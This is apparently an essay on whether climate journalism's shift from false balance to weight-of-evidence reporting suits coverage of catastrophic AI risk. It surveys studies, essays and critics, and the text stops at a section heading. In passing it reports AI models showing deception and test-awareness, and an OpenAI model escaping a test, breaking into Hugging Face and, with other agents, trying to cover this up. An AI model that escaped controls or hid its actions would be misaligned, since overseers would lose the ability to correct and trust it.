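# Climate journalism's shift from debate to consensus as a model for reporting AI risk

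## How climate coverage moved from debate to consensus

From about 1990 until the mid-2000s, leading American newspapers and television networks commonly presented scientists as divided over whether humans were causing global warming, and gave a small number of dissenters roughly as much attention as mainstream scientists. Most newspapers now treat the human contribution as established and report debate over what to do about it. Media scholars have measured this change, and it is now one possible model for reporting on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. Whether it is a good model depends partly on what changed in climate coverage and what did not.

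### Why reporters balance

The balance norm is the journalistic habit of showing fairness by quoting opposing sides of a dispute. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of the norm in climate news, uses the political scientist Robert Entman's definition, under which reporters should present legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides and give them "roughly equal attention". This rule is sensible in political reporting because it restrains partisan reporters and because journalists have no standing to declare a winner in a dispute about values.

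Science reporters also rely on balance because, on deadline, they usually cannot work out whether a claim about solar cycles, for example, is correct, but they can always telephone somebody who disputes it. The communication scholars Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". *Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007) points to another newsroom habit that encourages balance, the preference for personalities, which turns a scientific question into a dispute between two scientists. Two named people in conflict are easier to write about than an assessment with hundreds of authors. Journalists also fear being called biased. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a taxonomy of slanted reporting techniques, an accusation of bias can pressure them into over-correcting whether or not it is true.

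False balance means giving two views similar weight when the evidence or expert opinion heavily favors one. Boykoff and Boykoff in 2007 described the climate debate as thousands of scientists with peer-reviewed work against a few dozen naysayers who had generally not published their doubts in reviewed journals. A story that quotes one person from each side can misrepresent this imbalance even if every sentence in it is true, so a line-by-line fact-check will miss the error.

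The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists cover a dispute but say how much evidence and expert support each side has. Megan Imundo and colleagues used statements of this kind in the experiments behind Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022). Journalists can still include dissenters under this approach, as long as they tell readers how many there are and what evidence they have.

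### From 1988 to the present

Global warming became a major news subject in the United States in 1988. During a summer of heat and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human-caused warming was under way. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, warned that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment" with the planet. That year, two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an assessment body with a mandate to review research and state what is known, disputed and unknown.

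The IPCC published its first report in 1990. In its second, in 1995, it found "a discernible human influence on the global climate", and in its third, in 2001, it attributed most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activities. In 2007 it put the probability of that conclusion above 90%, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Governments moved less steadily. They signed a framework treaty in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified. They achieved little at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, then concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015.

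### What the Boykoffs counted

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how the American "prestige press" covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for "global warming" and found 3,543 news articles, excluding editorials, columns and letters. They drew a random sample of 636, of which 340 addressed whether humans contribute to warming. The percentages in the study refer to those 340 articles.

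Boykoff and Boykoff sorted each article by the overall impression it gave. In a trial run, they coded articles independently and agreed 93% of the time. The largest group, 52.65% of the relevant articles, gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35.29% presented both sides but stressed the human contribution. A further 6.18% stressed doubt about any human role, and 5.88% presented only the case for one. They treated the second group as the closest to the science, so their standard of accuracy was a story that reported the dispute and indicated which way the evidence pointed.

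A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* article gave equal attention to what "some scientists believe" about carbon dioxide and to skeptics who argued that there was no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. In a 1995 *Washington Post* article, the astrophysicist Piers Corbyn predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

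In 1988 and 1989, most articles stressed the human contribution. Balanced accounts became the norm in 1990, and from then until 2002 the newspapers' coverage differed from the scientific view by a statistically significant margin every year. The Boykoffs attribute the change to the politicisation of the subject and the emergence of a small, well-publicised group of skeptics, some of them backed by industry. Government officials had also overtaken scientists as the most cited sources.

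This result deserves some caution for its early years. Boykoff began his later study of television with 1995 because he judged that the scientific consensus emerged clearly in that year. By his dating, the articles of 1990 to 1994 departed from a consensus that was still forming. The same caution doesn't apply to the articles of 1996 to 2002, which appeared after the consensus was clear.

The Boykoffs also measured how newspapers covered action on warming. Of 367 relevant articles, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Another 10.63% clearly favoured immediate, mandatory measures, and 11.17% favoured caution or voluntary steps. The Boykoffs again counted the balanced articles as biased, because in their view the scientific community had agreed that mandatory action was necessary.

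### Did the public believe in warming anyway?

John Fleck, a newspaper science writer, objected sharply to that second count. He argued on his blog, Inkstain, that the IPCC assembles the science and leaves policymakers to decide what must be done and when, so a story that quotes people for and against immediate emissions cuts is not falsely balanced. "That's explaining the debate," he wrote. In one of the Boykoffs' opening examples, a *Washington Post* report, Bush administration officials cited uncertainty as their reason for caution. Fleck noted that the reporter was covering a policy choice.

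Fleck was right on this point, and Maxwell Boykoff came close to conceding it. In a 2008 article, Boykoff saw clear consensus that humans contribute to climate change, but he called whether it is a "serious threat" a judgment call worth legitimate debate. Fleck welcomed the distinction in *Boykoff revisited* (2008), and granted that the 2004 paper had found significant problems in how journalists characterised the science itself.

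Fleck's other objection came from Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy. In a comment on *Framing of climate science* (2005), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Pielke wrote, "The public overwhelmingly believes global warming to be real and consequential". If so, newspapers could hardly have held back American policy by keeping the public in doubt. He repeated the argument in *The Battle for U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change is Over* (2007), citing a *New York Times*/CBS News poll in which 84% of Americans saw human activity as at least contributing to warming, and 60% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats wanted immediate action.

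In *The False Objectivity of "Balance"* (2005), the climate scientist Michael Mann likened equal time for contrarians to giving the Flat Earth Society an equal say with NASA in designing a satellite. Pielke replied: "The balance issue is not about science. It is about politics." He argued that newspapers rarely cover science for its own sake and that politics typically has two sides.

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that balanced reporting kept the public ignorant and that public ignorance kept the government from acting. It does much less to weaken the claim that half the articles misdescribed the state of the science, because a poll can't show whether articles were accurate, only whether readers believed them.

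The polls also support Pielke less than they appear to, because a person can accept that the planet is warming and still think that scientists are split over it. In WorldPublicOpinion's *Americans on Climate Change* (2005), barely more than half of respondents perceived a scientific consensus, even after a sharp rise over the previous year. In WorldPublicOpinion's summary of the same poll, 51% of those who saw a consensus favoured steps with significant costs, against 17% of those who thought scientists were divided. This is a correlation, and people who want action may simply be more willing to believe that scientists agree. Some years later, Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale asked Americans to estimate how climate scientists felt about global warming, and only 13% got it right, according to KUNC's *Climate Change* (2011).

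Common Dreams (2009) described Pew Research Center polling in which belief in human-caused warming fell from 47% to 36% in 18 months. Pew's question differed from the one in Pielke's poll, so the levels are not comparable, but a drop of that size within one series suggests that opinion was less firm than he had supposed.

### The gap closes

Television coverage was balanced more often than newspaper coverage had been. In *Lost in translation*, Boykoff (2007) applied much the same categories to a sample of 115 out of 213 segments from the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1995 through 2004. He classed 69% as balanced and 28% as depicting a significant human contribution. Adding three CNN programmes brought the balanced share to 70%. Network coverage diverged significantly from the scientific view in every year but 1995, although the annual figures are rough because they rest on about a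 dozen segments each. In 2004 the three networks drew 28.8 million viewers an evening, about eleven times the audience of cable news.

By then the newspapers were already changing. In *Flogging a dead norm?* (2007), Boykoff compared American and British newspapers from 2003 to 2006. He found that American coverage diverged significantly from the science in 2003 and 2004 and less in 2005 and 2006, while British coverage never diverged in a major way. According to DeSmog's *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, But U.S. Still Behind the U.K* (2007), American papers balanced more than 35% of their stories in 2003, while British papers quoted contrarians in 1.67% of theirs. By 2006, the American figure had fallen enough that it no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

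In *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, the journalist Chris Mooney gives Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* some credit for the shift in American newspapers, but the film came out in May 2006 and cannot account for the change in 2005. His comparison of the United States with Britain is more instructive. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, publicly challenged ExxonMobil's support for views outside the mainstream. The large American scientific bodies mostly stayed out of the fight, though Mooney considered the opposition much more influential in the United States. Reporters in both countries had the same IPCC reports, so a scientific consensus was evidently not enough by itself to stop false balance where a political party and an organised lobby contested it.

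Boykoff's British sample included only three quality papers, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Times*. Four British tabloids misrepresented the scientific agreement in about a quarter of their coverage from 2000 through 2006.

The largest later study, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), covers 4,856 articles published from 2005 through 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two coders read each article independently. The team set aside 2,194 articles that took no discernible view on the causes of warming, leaving 2,662. The table compares the results with those of the two American studies.

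| Impression the story gave | Four US newspapers, 1988–2002 | Three US television networks, 1995–2004 | 17 newspapers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 5.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Significant human contribution, alongside natural variation | 35.3% | 28.0% | 90.0% |
| Roughly equal weight to human and natural causes | 52.6% | 69.3% | 5.6% |
| Human contribution doubtful or negligible | 6.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

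The columns are not strictly comparable. Only two of the four newspapers from the 2004 study appear in the last column: the *New York Times*, with 91% of its articles in the accurate category, and the *Washington Post*, with 94%. The *Wall Street Journal* is one of the two missing. McAllister and colleagues also included editorials and letters, which the Boykoffs had left out and which would probably lower the score. They were fairly generous about what counted as accurate. One of their examples is a *New York Times* item about a senator's plans for a bill to cut emissions, which takes the human cause for granted without discussing it. But a large part of what had changed was that journalists now took the human cause for granted.

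Progress was uneven. The share of accurate coverage fell to 82% in 2010, after the disappointing Copenhagen summit and the release of climate researchers' emails hacked from the University of East Anglia. It peaked at 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement.

*Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) analysed articles from Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States and surveyed the journalists who wrote them. Reporters still quoted contrarians, but increasingly in a context that dismissed their claims. This is close to weight-of-evidence reporting, but rebutting denial takes space away from the disputes climate researchers and governments actually have.

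### Where false balance survived

The lowest-scoring newspapers in the five-country study were all conservative: Canada's *National Post* (71% accurate), Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* (also 71%), and Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* (73%). In the *National Post*, 20% of relevant articles cast the human contribution as negligible or denied warming altogether, while 9% gave the consensus and opposing views equal weight. The *Mail* titles had a similar split. These papers took a side more often than they gave false balance, so a rule against false balance would not have fixed most of the problem.

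Climate scepticism has faded even from British opinion pages. Simon Cocks, James Painter and Dan Hunt compared 303 editorials and opinion pieces from 2013–14 and 2023–24 in research commissioned by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a non-profit, and described in its release *Climate science scepticism disappearing from UK newspapers*. Press Gazette's *Climate change scepticism almost extinct from UK national press* reported that scepticism that climate change is real had "almost entirely disappeared", while pieces that dismissed or contested climate policies had become slightly more common. Painter (2023) had already described this shift towards "response skepticism", and insisted on separating legitimate policy discussion from false claims by organised groups.

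It is harder to say whether the press balances policy disputes badly. Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three national American newspapers as releases calling for it. DeSmog's *Mainstream News Prioritises Big Business and Opponents of Climate Action* (2020) presented this result as evidence of media bias. In Europe, *The role of the press in reproducing the climate action contrarian framings* (2024) covers 1,516 texts from 203 newspapers that mentioned five think tanks known for obstructing climate action. Most of the coverage repeated the think tanks' framing. Because the sample contains only texts that mention those think tanks, it cannot show how common such coverage is. Fleck's objection also applies to both studies, since no body of experts has determined what share of attention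 opponents of a carbon tax deserve.

There is less evidence about coverage outside newspapers. Boykoff's television study left out Fox News, which held 55% of the cable news audience in 2004, because he could not obtain its segments, and McAllister and colleagues did not study broadcasters. Climate coverage in online video has meanwhile worsened. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) examined YouTube from 2019 to 2025 and found a shift from "old denial" to "new denial", which attacks climate solutions or the trustworthiness of climate science more than the fact of warming. Since about 2021, more channels have produced new denial than old denial. Individual creators dominate, with about 90 channels a month by early 2025, but traditional news outlets have also published more of it since 2023.

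In all these counts, researchers had to establish what scientists agreed on before they could call a story falsely balanced. For the causes of warming, they could take that from the IPCC. When the Boykoffs also accused policy coverage of false balance, they had no comparable authority to cite. A reporter covering catastrophic risk from AI likewise has to establish whether qualified researchers agree on enough about the risk itself, as distinct from what governments should do about it, that giving a dissenter equal space would mislead readers.

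## The case for covering AI risk as reporters now cover warming

Some journalists think newsrooms are making the same mistake with AI that they made with warming. Shakeel Hashim set out this view in *The media reckons with AGI*, a December 2024 essay for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the news business. Hashim works for Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains reporters to cover AI and pays for their work, so he has a professional interest in persuading newsrooms to cover AI more. He names his employer in the essay.

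### Hashim's essay

Hashim opens with James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony, which he calls a perfect opportunity for journalists to cover warming with the urgency it deserved. Instead, he writes, they "peddled both-sidesism" for decades, so the public and policymakers took the problem much less seriously than they should have. He fears the same mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

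Hashim writes that most journalists respond to talk of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", because they assume that executives invented it as marketing. People inside AI companies told him otherwise, and many expected AGI within two years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the Senate that it was "an entirely serious goal". Even Yann LeCun of Meta, a long-time sceptic, expected it within a decade or two. "They could be wrong," Hashim adds, since people have wrongly thought AGI was imminent before. He cut that sentence from the highlights he ran in his newsletter, Transformer, as *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, although his argument depends on it. He is asking reporters to take the possibility of AGI seriously, and he doesn't claim to know that it will come true.

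He asks newsrooms to stop dismissing talk of AGI as a marketing stunt, to expand their AI coverage significantly, and to examine what a world with AGI could look like. This examination includes reporting on how police and armies would use AGI, how it would affect inequality, and whether governments are doing enough about catastrophic risks.

Hashim writes very little about catastrophe in the essay. His main complaint is that almost everyone who seriously considers imminent AGI works at an AI company, which leaves those companies to make decisions for everybody else. His essay becomes a case about catastrophic risk only if the reader adds that AGI could escape human control or help somebody cause mass harm. Many of the scientists he cites believe this, but it is a separate claim from AGI coming soon.

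His climate history is also slightly wrong. American newspapers responded to Hansen at first, and fell back on balancing opposing views only from 1990. If AI follows the same course, the risky period for journalism will come after the first wave of serious coverage, when parties and lobbies have taken sides.

### From the warning to the front page

The argument starts with who is giving the warning. In 2023 the leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, were among those who signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is known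 as their p(doom). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI, relies more on observation. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, a 2026 interview, he pointed to concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year". Some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, such as recognising that they are being tested.

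Next comes the charge that journalists don't treat the warning as news. Hashim discussed this with the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *38.4*, an interview from January 2025. Filan had noticed that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expected dangerous AI soon, yet he doubted that the *New York Times* had recently asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle an AGI catastrophe better. He compared this with the way reporters profile Christians who await the end times without asking which candidate would hasten the Second Coming. Hashim agreed that many journalists treat such beliefs as "kooky interesting ideas", and thought that most simply don't accept them. (A few days after the recording, a column on AGI and the election did appear.)

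AI companies have made their own warnings easy to dismiss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that a firm that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development sounds like a hypocrite or an advertiser. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Hashim asks why Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes such timid policies if he believes the danger is extreme, and says the mismatch invites readers to hear "hype and bluster". Hashim adds that dismissing the warning could be a fatal mistake if Amodei is right.

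There is fairly good evidence that the fear is sincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Many people read this as a blunder or as fear marketing before the company's stock market launch. But Casey Newton (2026) pointed out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Anthropic had a chatbot to sell. Newton, a technology columnist, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He accepts that AI companies are flawed messengers but thinks people should take their warnings seriously. Sincerity answers the accusation of marketing, but sincere people are often wrong. Hashim told Filan that journalists' scepticism was "very justified", because technologists have long promised to change the world and "lots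 of the times it is bullshit".

### What delay could cost

A newsroom that heavily covers a danger that turns out to be imaginary has wasted reporters' time, frightened readers and perhaps neglected other harms. If it ignores a real danger, the public and legislators may learn of it only after companies have made the important decisions. The second mistake could do far more damage, so a warning can deserve attention even if it is unlikely to prove true.

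Two features of AI strengthen this reasoning. First, the companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so, as Axios notes, they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. A reporter who waits for public proof will therefore be late. Second, the harm could be irreversible. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) calls climate change the stronger known risk and AI the more uncertain one, but thinks a loss of human control could be harder to undo than severe warming. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies and used AI to help draft the essay, concludes that the burden of proof should fall on "the people saying everything is fine".

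Severity alone cannot shift the burden of proof, because then anyone could shift it by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. The credentials and reasons of the people giving the warning must also count, which is why defenders of covering AI risk like warming rely so heavily on Hinton and Bengio.

Axios offers a more modest comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. No editor would hold that story until somebody had refined the number. But an aircraft engineer could draw on crash records and tests, whereas a p(doom) of 10% can be, in Axios' phrase, "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". The comparison therefore supports reporting the warning and asking how its author arrived at it, but not reporting 10% as a measurement.

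The harm from delay also depends on how much news coverage changes what people believe and what governments do. Hashim writes that poor climate journalism "undoubtedly" had this effect. But Roger Pielke Jr. cited polls in which large majorities already accepted warming while newspapers were still presenting both sides, which makes Hashim's claim much less certain.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and that 60% of the electorate believe AI executives are telling the truth about real dangers. Yet AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues. Most Americans are therefore aware of the danger, whatever the failings of news coverage. Hashim's argument is more defensible as a claim about priority, since people can believe in a risk and seldom think about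 it, and about understanding, which those polls did not measure.

### Whether the press still ignores the warning

Hashim's description of scoffing reporters soon drew objections. By spring 2025 the *New York Times* columnists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose, along with Newton and Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker*, had all urged people to take AGI more seriously. The technology critic Max Read answered them in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025): "I don't think journalists have been underestimating AI." In his view, the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were clearly not sceptics, and they mistook hostile replies on social media for the opinion of the press. He had a point about the columnists, who were hardly outsiders, but Hashim was talking about ordinary reporters and editors. Neither man offered a count of how many of them were sceptics.

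In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 159 million views within days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described a surge in public attention. The Center had organised the 2023 extinction statement. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the critic Karl Bode (2026) accused the press of passing on "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" from the technology industry, though he agreed that hasty adoption of AI could kill people at scale. Hugh Linehan (2026), in his *Irish Times* media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

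After that month, it is hard to argue that journalists ignore the warning. Events have partly met the demand for more coverage, but not the demand for better coverage.

### Too few reporters

Hashim estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding Tarbell's own fellows. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post one of his Tarbell colleagues wrote in a personal capacity in early 2025, cites the estimate without explaining how he counted. Twenty looks low given the outlets he listed to Filan, which included several national newspapers with dedicated AI staff and a technology press that constantly covers AI. The estimate is also nearly two years old. A shortage of AI reporters is easier to believe, because AI reporters told Hashim they had far more stories than time. He blamed journalism's poor finances and the speed of change in AI.

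This is the most persuasive part of the case because it addresses a cause of false balance. Science reporters quoted both sides partly because they couldn't check the claims themselves. A reporter who understands how a company tested its model can examine the company's warning or reassurance without needing an opponent's response. Hashim told Filan that Tarbell took some inspiration from climate groups that connect journalists with experts.

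People can want such reporters without believing that a catastrophe is coming. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites as a success a *Vox* investigation that exposed OpenAI's secrecy agreements with staff, which the company promptly changed. It also cites Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay on the "race to god-like AI", which reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce. The post concedes that the impact of a single article is hard to measure.

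### More coverage, or less room for doubters

After the extinction statement, Columbia Journalism Review's newsletter gave a further reason for coverage. *Q&A* (2023) argued that experts may not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, but their debate would seem to make AI "an existential question". The newsletter then interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who believes in covering "the most important things first and most strongly", but he also stressed that scientists differed significantly over whether AGI would ever arrive.

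The magazine's reasoning is a reason to cover AI, but it doesn't establish who is right. It should also make climate reporters uneasy, because in the 1990s journalists saw that some scientists disputed human-caused warming and made the dispute their story. A debate among experts can be a good reason to cover a subject, but reporters need to know what share of experts is on each side to decide how much room each deserves. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) has since advised against hype about the supposed humanity of machines, and a newsroom can follow that advice while covering the risk in full.

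To accept that AI risk deserves more coverage from better-equipped reporters, you need to think that the danger is credible and would be grave, that present reporting falls short, and that better reporting could help in time. You don't need to think that catastrophe is likely or that experts agree.

The other demand is that reporters give doubters less space. This requires a specific proposition that the doubters reject, such as "humans are warming the planet", and that a large majority of qualified researchers accept on published evidence. The size of the stakes is irrelevant here. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify enormous coverage, but a person who gives that estimate still thinks extinction probably won't happen. Hinton and a researcher who puts the risk near zero disagree about a probability, and how much space the skeptic deserves depends on surveys of experts and on the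 evidence.

Hashim's recommendations depend only on the first set of premises. His climate comparison suggests the second, since the "both-sidesism" he condemns was wrong only because there was the "scientific consensus" he also mentions. He was more careful when he told Filan that reporters should treat AGI as a hypothetical and ask what would follow for the economy, politics and catastrophic risk. His colleague was more explicit about this distinction after the post on AI journalism criticised outlets for treating AGI as mere hype and a commenter replied that accurate journalism can't "prematurely cut off the skeptical view". The colleague largely agreed, called sceptical coverage legitimate, and complained that too few articles presented the strongest arguments on both sides, an approach that would have been wrong for climate reporters in 2000.

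Other writers are less patient with doubters. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk uses the language of climate politics to describe people who don't accept that AI will divide history in two. An essay quoted in Max Read's *The AI backlash backlash* scolds the "AI is fake and sucks" crowd for studying what AI does worst while researchers improve what it does best. Rapid progress is a good reason to give less space to people who say the systems barely work, but a much weaker reason to give less to people who think they work very well and will remain under control. *VET*, Meredith Ringel Morris's (2026) framework for sorting public claims about AI, helpfully separates "AI Denial" from "AI Normalcy", and Read points out that some sceptics doubt only that anyone will make money from AI.

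The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* shows how easily the climate comparison can be used to make opposing arguments. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) accused the film of false balance, and quoted a reviewer who objected that both its "doomer" and its "accelerationist" speakers had made extreme predictions with little pushback. Balancing people who expect AI to ruin the world against people who expect it to save the world can leave out everyone who expects neither. A reporter can't tell how serious that omission is without knowing how many qualified researchers are in each group.

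## The case that the climate model does not fit AI risk

Journalists cannot say what share of qualified researchers fears a catastrophe until they decide who is qualified. Philip Ball, a British science writer, doubts that a job at an AI company should count as a qualification, and argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. His essay was one of many attacks on the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The attacks rest on different grounds, so refuting one does not refute the others.

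### Builders as experts

Ball thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who had put the risk above 10%, were sincerely worried, but he criticizes the interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he pointed to a recent episode in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball says he could have improvised that answer himself, without inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball described Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

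Building an AI model and judging how a civilisation might end take different kinds of knowledge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, makes this distinction more precisely than Ball does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) treats Coxon as a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he worked at the two companies for about three years. Marcus sees much less reason to trust such people on how the rest of the world works. He complains that they imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about war.

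By that standard, Ball goes too far. The people who test a model know more than a science writer about whether it deceives its testers, and discounting all industry testimony would ignore what they know. But whether deception could lead to human extinction also depends on weapons, disease and government, where machine-learning researchers have no special expertise. Climate scientists' authority was similarly limited. It covered the causes of warming but not emissions policy, as John Fleck insisted.

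Ball's second essay makes a bolder claim, that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He argues that companies set the terms of debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose work is beyond the rest of us. He thinks the real argument is about this framing, and that haggling over percentages misses it. His own history doesn't fit the claim very well. The industry may have spread the story, but the earlier warnings he lists came from people who didn't run AI companies. They were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

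Ball is more persuasive about particular words. Many reports said that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". This account puts the responsibility on OpenAI. But inattentive operators are part of what worries people who fear a loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the break-in and tried to cover it up.

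### A story that suits the industry

Karl Bode focuses more on who benefits from talk of doomsday than on who is speaking. Bode writes that such talk helps technology companies overstate what their software can do, builds support for protectionist laws, distances executives from their own bad choices, and draws attention away from regulators who no longer function. It also benefits publishers, who can chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

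*The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) gives an example of what such coverage can crowd out. In September 2026, while extinction led the news, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had spent months helping a user plan a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned one of the killer's accounts without alerting the authorities, and a second account stayed open. Reporters could document that harm from the killer's exchanges with the chatbot, but they have no such record for a future extinction.

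*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) and *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) make a similar accusation about motives. A warning that is useful to a company can still be true, so the motive alone doesn't show whether the warning is true.

Bode's case is weakest where he describes the warning itself. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says Coxon and Hubinger predict that software will gain full human awareness and then kill everybody. The warning, as widely quoted, is that AI could kill everybody, with no mention of awareness. Bode also emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic but omits the more than two years Coxon had spent on a technical team at OpenAI. He quotes Coxon agreeing with Donald Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed" and calls this denialism,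 though the remark is about extreme scenarios and doesn't dispute that humans cause warming. The remark is still awkward for anyone who wants AI warnings to have the same standing as climate science.

Despite his insults, Bode makes a serious point about priorities. He accepts that people might use AI to develop bioweapons or dismantle an energy grid, and that automated hacking has reached a frightening speed and scale. He objects to reporters who pass over dangers with human culprits in favour of the one for which he sees "zero evidence".

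### Many guests from one movement

The philosopher Émile P. Torres complains in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that major outlets keep interviewing members of a single intellectual movement, among them Bostrom, Soares, Coxon and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, without explaining what the movement believes. Torres belonged to it from 2009 to 2019 and calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Torres, their adherents share the hope that people will create or become a posthuman species that spreads through the universe.

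Torres thinks this changes the meaning of words that readers believe they understand, such as "existential risk" and "aligned." Bostrom's term "existential risk" denotes, in Torres's paraphrase, any event that would prevent that posthuman future, which is different from a threat to the people now alive. If a company aligned a superintelligence with the movement's values, Torres argues, our biological species would almost certainly die out. Torres (2026) explains in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that most of the movement wants transformed human beings, such as people with uploaded minds, to take our place. Those who want this would presumably call it survival, so it isn't the extinction that Hubinger was warning about.

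The media critic Jeff Jarvis has a similar complaint about vocabulary. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026), he says that technologists and the public mean different things by "safety", "regulation" and even "future", and that credulous reporters don't notice. In *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story* (2026), Downes judged an earlier, longer Jarvis essay on the same theme overstated and crude but "not wrong".

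A shared worldview makes agreement among researchers less informative, which is a problem for anyone who wants to report a consensus. If ten researchers took an argument from the same books and friends, their agreement doesn't amount to ten independent confirmations. Torres doesn't put the point this way, but it may be the most damaging consequence of the argument. The argument applies better to Bostrom than to Hinton, who made his name building neural networks. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. Knowing where a belief came from also doesn't refute it. A reporter can do most of what Torres asks by saying which school a source belongs to, as economics reporters often do.

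### When "could" becomes a date

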